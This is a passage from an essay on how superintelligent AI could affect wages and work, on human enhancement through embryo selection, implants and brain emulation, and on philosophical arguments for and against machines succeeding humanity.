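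Workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero in either case. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second and a brain's at 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>. Using the low estimate for a brain, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of all computers. If computing power kept growing 3.75-fold a year, as recent trends in hardware and investment imply, computers would match the capacity of all human brains in under nine years. If AI needed about as many operations as a brain to do the same work, workers could then earn at most half of all income. After another hundredfold increase in computing power, they could earn at most about 1%.

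Most income would go to whoever owned the chips. Restrepo suggests taxing it to pay everyone a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns. Both would require governments to keep looking after people whose work they no longer needed, and the theory of gradual disempowerment gives reason to doubt that governments would.

### The slowest task

Charles Jones, whose growth equation underlies many models of an intelligence explosion, expects automation to change the economy much more slowly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat tasks as links in a chain, so that the weakest limits what the economy can produce. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share $s$ of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

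$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They use 0.3, based on past data. Infinitely good software, which is about 2% of the American economy, would then raise output by less than 1%. Infinitely good performance of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by less than a fifth. Even if machines were infinitely good at 95% of everything, output would be less than four times as high. These figures depend heavily on the elasticity, though. At 0.75, automating the cognitive third of the economy would more than triple output.

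As the output of machines becomes nearly free, people spend a growing share of their income on whatever still requires a human. In Jones and Tonetti's model, workers therefore eventually receive almost all income if 3% of tasks always require a human, but almost none if machines can do every task. In the first table, wages collapsed while some tasks still required people, because the number of machines was fixed and people were no longer scarce.

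Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks likely to need people for decades include running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Genewein and colleagues also expect some cognitive tasks to become bottlenecks, but point out that being a bottleneck would increase the pressure to automate a task. Automating a task that held up the whole economy would be more profitable than automating any other.

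In Jones and Tonetti's first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Growth rises only from about 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. The results are almost the same for 75 years whether or not machines can eventually do everything. In the second simulation, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and incomes become infinite around 2060.

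Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about growth to this emphasis on weak links. The assumed pace of improvement seems just as important. Machines' productivity at a given task grows faster than people's by 3.6 percentage points a year in the first simulation and 9.5 in the second. By comparison, a fourfold annual fall in cost means that a dollar buys 300% more AI work each year. That figure applies only to tasks AI can already do, but even the second simulation may assume too slow a pace for cognitive work.

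Jones and Tonetti's history is also uncertain because it relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks each industry had automated. Halving those estimates reduces the measured advantage of machines over people in private business from 3.6 percentage points a year to almost nothing.

### What employers have done so far

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no evidence of widespread job losses in data on millions of American workers up to June 2026 from ADP, a payroll company. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

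In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a gap of 16% after allowing for shocks to individual firms. The gap was concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work rather than assisting it. Employers mostly adjusted how many young people they employed rather than their pay, so wage statistics alone could miss the early effects of automation.

The weak job market for recent graduates may have causes other than AI. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. He suspects remote work, and the New York Fed found that companies are less willing to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do from home. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* adds that only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September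 2023, when graduates' advantage in the job market had already been shrinking for years. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had already tested for the effect of remote work by excluding jobs that people can do remotely, and still found the gap. ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026) reports, however, that in February they moved the earliest date at which AI could have had meaningful effects from 2022 to 2024, and accepted that other changes at the time could have caused the divergence. AI probably explains little of the early decline. But the gap has widened steadily since August 2025, long after the shift to remote work, and AI is a more plausible cause of that.

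These studies can show which jobs AI affects first and how employers react, but they provide very little evidence about superintelligence. Today's systems are uneven, so people still handle the parts of a job that AI does badly, and they can become more valuable when AI does the other parts well. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise over most of the range of automation and then fall steeply near the end. Stable or rising wages today are therefore equally consistent with a later collapse and with the long tail that would prevent one.

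### Jobs that need a human in them

Some work might stay with people even if machines could do it better. Korinek and Suh call such jobs nostalgic, and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there were enough of these jobs, labour would stay scarce and wages could keep growing even when full automation was technically possible.

Restrepo is more sceptical. He doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist if an AI one worked as well as the best humans, never got tired, knew its patient perfectly and was available at any hour. His model assumes that enough computing power can make up for any lack of human touch. This is probably right for surgery, where patients would choose whichever surgeon gave them the best chance of survival, but it is wrong for a sprint. A motorcycle is faster than any athlete, but even a better one couldn't replace the runners, because spectators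 come to see what a person can do. If a machine can't replace the person, the cost of computing power doesn't limit the person's wage.

The same job can involve both kinds of demand. An elderly man might prefer a machine to wash him, because it is less embarrassing, and still want a person to sit and talk with him. The number of care workers could then fall even if everyone still wanted some of their care to come from people.

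Spending on human company could support high wages across the economy. Suppose workers now receive 60 out of a total income of 100. If total income grew tenfold and people spent a fifth of it on things they wanted from other people, workers would receive 200. Their share would fall from 60% to 20%, but they would have more than three times as much. How many people could gain would depend on the job, since many people can be good company but very few can sprint fast enough to attract paying spectators.

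The law also reserves some jobs for people, often because somebody has to be accountable. Voters can remove a lawmaker, and a court can send a negligent engineer to prison, but punishing software is pointless. However, a law that requires a human signature doesn't require much human work. If a judge spent five minutes approving an AI system's draft instead of five hours writing the judgment, a court could handle the same cases with a sixtieth of the judges' time. A judge working that fast might not notice a bad draft, but would still take the blame for it.

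Korinek and Suh mention two ways nostalgic jobs could disappear. If machines became visibly fairer than human judges, defendants could reasonably object to being tried by a human. And if robots became hard to tell apart from people, customers might not know whether a person or a robot was serving them. Workers whose jobs depend on their being human would then need some way to prove that they are.

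### Professional chess

Chess players have competed with superior machines for about twenty years. Human help eventually stopped improving the programs' play, and a phone can now beat Magnus Carlsen. Yet Jones points out that chess is more popular than ever, and he suggests that people may choose to value other experiences that involve humans, such as art, music and sport.

Professional chess survived partly because organisers changed the rules to protect it. They search players for hidden devices, and they stopped adjourning long games overnight, when players could have consulted a computer. Machines also became part of chess broadcasts, which display a program's assessment of each position so that a beginner can see when a grandmaster has made a mistake.

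Playing chess may not pay as well as it used to. Garry Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played their 1990 world championship match for $3 million. Ding Liren and Gukesh Dommaraju played for $2.5 million in 2024, little more than a third as much after inflation. Computers may have had nothing to do with this, since the Cold War had made the earlier matches famous and the chess world later split into rival organisations. Some leading players now also earn money from online broadcasts, where viewers pay for the players' company as well as to watch them play.

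Chess is a poor model for most other work because its fans want to watch people struggle with a hard problem and don't need the solution. A company that hires an accountant needs correct accounts, and accounting has no paying audience. Professional chess also employs very few people, and only a small fraction of them can live on prize money. If other occupations survived in the same way, a few famous translators might still perform for audiences long after everyone else had started using machines.

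### Deciding what is worth doing

People may also still be needed to choose the goals. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but humans still decide which matrix to invert. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, makes a similar case for mathematicians, arguing that they look for understanding as well as proofs. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree, but mathematicians have largely forgotten his original proof. They still use the theory of Évariste Galois, which explained why there is no such formula and transformed algebra.

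This wouldn't protect mathematicians from a superintelligence, which could presumably also come up with theories like Galois's. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted that within a few years AI would propose insightful definitions and new conjectures as well as proofs. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible, partly because it demoralises young mathematicians, but it could still be true.

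No machine, however intelligent, can determine what people find worthwhile without some information from them. One patient may accept a painful treatment for six more months of life, while another with the same illness may not. An AI system could explain the options better than any doctor and predict a patient's choice fairly well, but she would still have a reason to make it herself. She would have an important role in her treatment, but it would be unpaid.

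## Whether humans could change too, and whether replacement would be acceptable

Humans could also become more intelligent as AI improves. Parents could choose embryos with a better genetic chance of high intelligence, surgeons could connect brains to computers, and engineers might one day run a copy of someone's brain as software. If one of these worked well enough, today's human level of intelligence might be a transitional stage for humans too.

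### Choosing embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and usually place one embryo in the womb. Before the transfer, a laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up thousands of tiny genetic effects into a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as height or intelligence. The parents then pick the embryo with the highest score.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated how much this could raise a child's IQ. With $n$ embryos, the expected gain over a random choice is roughly

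$$15 \, k_n \sqrt{\frac{h}{2}}$$

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The factor $k_n$ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of $n$ random draws exceeds the average, about 1.54 for ten embryos. The term $h$ is the share of the variation in IQ that the score can predict. The formula halves $h$ because siblings vary genetically only half as much as the whole population.

Shulman and Bostrom's figures correspond to a score that predicts 50% of the variation. A large study of siblings suggests that today's kind of score could never predict more than about 14%.

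| Number of embryos | Gain if the score predicts 50% | Gain if it predicts 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 6.1 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 10.0 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 12.9 points |

The newer estimate is lower because many scores partly predict the home a child grows up in. Parents who pass on certain genes may also have more money or books, but embryos from the same couple would all grow up in the same home. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* reports that predictions of IQ and school achievement were 60% weaker on average within families than between them. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* points out that a six-point gain is smaller than the average difference between two tests taken by the same person a month apart, and that ten healthy embryos is already an optimistic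 number.

The 14% limit may be too low. Researchers with a commercial score have reported better predictions between siblings, which would imply a gain of about 7 points from ten embryos. But they kept the method secret, so outsiders can't check the claim.

Small average gains could still matter if everyone used the technology. If the population gained six IQ points, the share of people above 145 would be about three and a half times as large. But IVF is expensive and unpleasant, and most parents don't need it. *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026) reports that at least two companies already offer to test embryos for intelligence, and that Britain, Germany and France ban this kind of selection, though with loopholes.

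Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They thought much larger changes would be possible if scientists could make human eggs and sperm from stem cells. A laboratory could then select the best embryo, turn its cells into eggs or sperm, make new embryos from those and select again. At the lower estimate, five rounds with ten embryos each would add about 30 IQ points if the gains added up. The gain from each round would probably shrink, though, as the embryos became more alike.

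Even then, the last embryo would have to grow up, and a human generation takes 20 to 30 years. A child selected as an embryo today probably wouldn't be doing research before 2050. A company that released a better AI model every six months would release about 50 by then. Between March 2023 and March 2026, METR's time horizon for leading AI systems rose from minutes to at least 16 hours.

### Connecting brains to computers

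A brain–computer interface records or stimulates nerve cells, and software translates between their signals and a computer. The best results have come from restoring abilities that people had lost. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues described a woman who could no longer speak clearly because of motor neurone disease. Electrodes in her brain picked up activity as she tried to speak, and a neural network turned it into text at 62 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. A year later Nicholas Card and colleagues reduced the share of wrong words to about 3% for a man with the same disease.

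Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that healthy people would gain little from a brain implant that they couldn't get from a screen. Their eyes already send the brain almost ten million bits a second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting this information. Faster input wouldn't necessarily speed up understanding, since people can look at a page of advanced mathematics in a second and still take a month to understand it. An interface that transforms a patient's life could even slow a healthy person's communication, because ordinary conversation already runs at about 160 words a minute.

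A better implant would have to help with understanding, which is much harder because every brain stores its concepts in its own pattern of connections. Engineers therefore can't copy knowledge of French into a brain as they would copy a file.

Suppose they solved this, and a woman could think with an AI system as easily as she remembers her own name. The AI could improve every few months, but her neurons would work no faster than before. In chess, people who worked with programs contributed less as the programs got better, and the same could happen to her. She would be part of a superhuman system, but the system might eventually do almost as well without her.

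### Running a brain as software

Brain emulation would avoid this problem by putting the whole mind on a computer. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, describes the steps. Scientists would scan a preserved brain in very fine detail, software would identify the neurons and their connections, and a computer would simulate their behavior together. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a fairly simple simulation of neurons would take about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, and a more detailed one about 10<sup>22</sup>.

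The largest supercomputers reached the lower figure in 2022, but nobody can yet emulate even a worm. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) concludes that the main obstacle is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. No one has recorded the activity of any animal's entire brain at the level of single neurons.

A wiring diagram leaves out much of what we need to know to explain how a brain works. Scientists published a map of the connections between the worm *C. elegans*'s 302 neurons in 1986, yet The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) still proposes the worm for a first real attempt to work out how a whole brain's functions arise from its molecules and cells. A map shows which neurons touch, but it doesn't directly show how strongly each one affects the next or how chemicals in the brain change how the neurons behave. According to *The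 State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, the ability to map brains is growing faster than the ability to record what they do.

Scientists have now mapped the full wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a map of part of a mouse's visual cortex. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost of mapping a neuron, about $16,000 in 1986, will approach $1 by 2030. At $1 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $86 billion. If the cost kept halving about every three years, as those figures imply, it would fall to $1 billion around 2050.

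AI could make mapping a brain cheaper sooner. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate for a mouse brain of up to $300 million for the images and $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the tracing of neurons. At least 95% of the total would go to this visual checking, which AI might take over.

According to the 2025 report, a faithful emulation of a fly's or a small fish's brain is increasingly plausible, perhaps within a decade. A human brain has roughly a million times as many neurons as a fly's. Scientists also can't yet decode memories from a preserved brain. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes emulation, describes a $100,000 prize for the first person to decode a non-trivial one, and nobody has won it.

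If human emulation worked, it would end the long wait between generations. An emulated person running a hundred times faster than a brain would live through 25 years in three months, and could be copied. But emulation would probably need a lot of help from advanced AI, so it is a more plausible way for people to catch up with superintelligent AI than to reach superintelligence first.

### Would it still be the same person?

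For someone thinking about uploading, or moving their mind to a computer, it matters whether the upload would have experiences and whether it would be them. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, approaches the first question by imagining a gradual replacement. Tiny devices learn how each of a person's neurons responds to its inputs and then take over from it one by one, so the person behaves the same throughout. There are three things that could happen to her experience:

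- It could vanish all at once. Then a single neuron would make the difference between a full conscious life and none at all, which seems very unlikely.
- It could fade. At some point she might see only in black and white while sincerely praising the colours of a sunset, so she would be badly wrong about her own experience without any fault in her reasoning.
- It could stay as it was, which Chalmers considers by far the most plausible.

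People who think that only living tissue can have experiences can reasonably reply that the devices reproduce whatever the neurons would have done, including everything that makes her praise the sunset. She would praise it whether or not she still saw the colours, so her words are not evidence either way. Chalmers's argument therefore depends on how hard it is to believe that someone could be so wrong about her own mind. It also assumes that a device can copy everything relevant about a neuron.

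Even if an upload were conscious, it might not be the same person as the original. Chalmers gives an argument on each side. If a computer scanned Dave's brain and created an upload without harming him, he would still be Dave, and the upload would seem to be a copy. Destroying his original body shouldn't turn that copy into Dave. But suppose surgeons replaced 1% of his brain with artificial parts each month for 100 months. It seems absurd to say that any one operation killed him, so he should survive them all.

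Both arguments are persuasive, but they support opposite conclusions. One response is that the scanned Dave survives twice, in his old body and in the computer, and that this kind of survival is what matters. Another is that only the slow process preserves him, because each stage grows out of the one before. Chalmers leans towards optimism about uploading in general but is confident only that gradual replacement is the safest kind. In a 2009 survey he cites, 38% of professional philosophers leaned towards saying that someone would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an identical one from new matter, and 31% leaned towards saying they would die.

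Some philosophers think the optimists have misunderstood what a person is. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that a computer could receive a mind only if minds were abstract, like novels, which can exist in many copies. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* adds that if a person is just a pattern, survival may not matter in the way that makes people want to upload. For example, someone might take little comfort in learning that a stranger with all her memories would wake up tomorrow.

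Chalmers thinks someone could also survive becoming much more intelligent, provided that the changes were gradual and each stage had enough in common with the last. That seems right, since an 80-year-old woman has little in common with the toddler she once was but is still the same person. But gradual change doesn't guarantee that anything in particular about a person lasts. After a thousand small upgrades, someone might no longer care about their family or anyone else. They would have survived, but whether they still had a human life would depend on what they had kept.

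### The case for welcoming successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in his 1988 book of that name. He expected them to inherit our culture as children do, and eventually to leave us behind. People already accept that their descendants will replace them, and Moravec thought it mattered little whether those descendants carried human genes.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks succession is inevitable. In an interview with Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, he gave four reasons:

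1. No government or organisation can make humanity act on a single plan.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepts all four, though the last is open to doubt. The most intelligent people usually work for someone else, but a much larger gap in ability could have a different effect. Sutton allows that the successors might be AI-enhanced humans. Even if his argument is sound, it doesn't show that succession would be good, since something can be inevitable and still worth delaying, as death is.

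Sutton has a separate argument for welcoming replacement. He sees designed minds as the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life, and in *The future of AI* he recommends embracing AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He says we can choose whether to regard AI systems as our offspring, and he warns humans against feeling entitled to run the future because they were here first. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a talk in which he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be wrong.

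The qualities most people admire in each other, such as curiosity, courage or kindness, don't obviously depend on being made of cells. If machines had more of these qualities than we do, and enjoyed their lives more, we would need some other reason to prefer humans. That seems a better argument for letting machines replace us than the place of that replacement in the history of the universe.

Patel replies that kinship isn't enough reason to hand someone the future, since the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand it to them. Parents can let their children choose their own careers and still teach them to be honest, and he would like developers to treat AI the same way. Sutton doubts there are values everyone could agree to teach, but he thinks change should be voluntary.

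That condition fits badly with his argument that succession is inevitable. A voluntary succession would require some way for people to refuse. If succession is going to happen because nobody can stop it, it will happen to people who never agreed to it.

### The case for human survival and self-government

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to our own species in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined aliens wiser and fairer than we are who conclude that the world would be better if they managed or removed us. A human who agreed with the aliens' reasoning would still have to ask which side they were on. Williams thought humans could reasonably stand by each other without having to show that the universe cared about them. His view is almost the opposite of Sutton's advice to take the point of view of the universe.

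Critics, including the philosopher Julian Savulescu, object that racists also favour a group simply because they belong to it. But loyalty doesn't have to involve contempt. A mother can save her own child first without thinking that other children matter less or that she may harm them. In the same way, loyalty seems a good reason for people to refuse to give up their place to machines, but they could still owe the machines decent treatment. Loyalty doesn't seem to justify keeping a conscious machine as a slave.

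Human survival may also matter for the sake of people alive now. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine that everyone has become infertile. Nobody would die any earlier, yet he thinks many activities, including cancer research, would seem pointless. People's projects depend on others coming after them. Machine successors might satisfy a mathematician whose theorems they would extend, but they would mean less to someone who hoped her great-grandchildren would sing her village's songs.

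Self-government is a separate issue, because people could lose it and still live comfortably. A colonial power might build better roads than a local government, but the people it ruled could still reasonably want independence. Sutton replies that most people have never had much influence over states or nuclear weapons. That is true, but other humans do have that influence, and the rest can sometimes vote them out or overthrow them. If AI made all the important decisions, no human would have that influence.

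### Whether successors would feel or care

Much of this disagreement would disappear if people knew what the successors would be like. Bostrom warns in *Superintelligence* of a future full of wonderful technology but with nobody to experience it, like "a Disneyland without children". Machines could explore the galaxy and prove theorems, yet nothing would be good or bad for any of them. Anyone who values the future for the lives in it should regard this as a catastrophe, and Moravec's comparison of the machines to our children would no longer make sense.

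Chalmers's argument about gradual replacement can't settle whether AI successors would be conscious. It concerns a system that copies the organisation of a particular brain, and a language model is organised very differently. Someone could therefore be confident that an uploaded person feels pain but have no idea whether a chatbot does.

Conscious successors might also care about the wrong things. A civilisation of machines might take intense pleasure in sorting numbers but have no friendships, no curiosity about anything else and no objection to cruelty. If pleasure is all that matters, such a future could be excellent. Most people would probably think something important had been lost, though they might disagree about what. But it would be a mistake to insist that successors share every human value, since by the same rule our ancestors would have demanded that we keep slaves and burn heretics.

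If the successors were conscious and shared the values we would keep after reflection, the strongest remaining objection would be about how they took over. Families who freely chose to upload their minds or have fewer biological children could bring about a succession without wronging anyone. But if the successors drove people off their land or let them starve, building a good future afterward would not excuse it.

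### What people would live for

If people survived and machines served them well, they might still wonder what to do. Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* is about a "solved world", where technology can do everything people need at least as well as they can. Besides replacing paid work, technology could remove the need for things people often say they would do without jobs, such as exercising, shopping for nice things and raising their children. A drug could keep them fit, an AI system that knew their tastes could choose better presents, and a robot might be a more patient parent. Much of what people do for its own sake also has a practical purpose, and it might lose some of its appeal without that purpose.

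Bostrom replies that there is more to a good life than being useful. People could still have pleasure, beautiful and interesting experiences, and activities they value in themselves. They could also give themselves purposes, as players do in games. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. People who climb a mountain that has a cable car already do this. Suits argued that people in utopia would spend their time on games.

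Some purposes would remain without anybody having to invent them. A robot might read a bedtime story with better voices, but a boy may want his father to read it. No machine can keep a promise for the person who made it, or be the old friend a dying woman wants to see. These purposes depend on people still wanting things from each other, so they would be weaker if everyone preferred the company of machines.

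They also wouldn't suit everyone equally. A nurse may find her work meaningful because patients would suffer without her, and she can't recreate that in a game where nobody is really ill. Technology could perhaps change her so that she stopped minding. She might reasonably refuse, because she wanted to be needed, and feeling content wouldn't make her needed.
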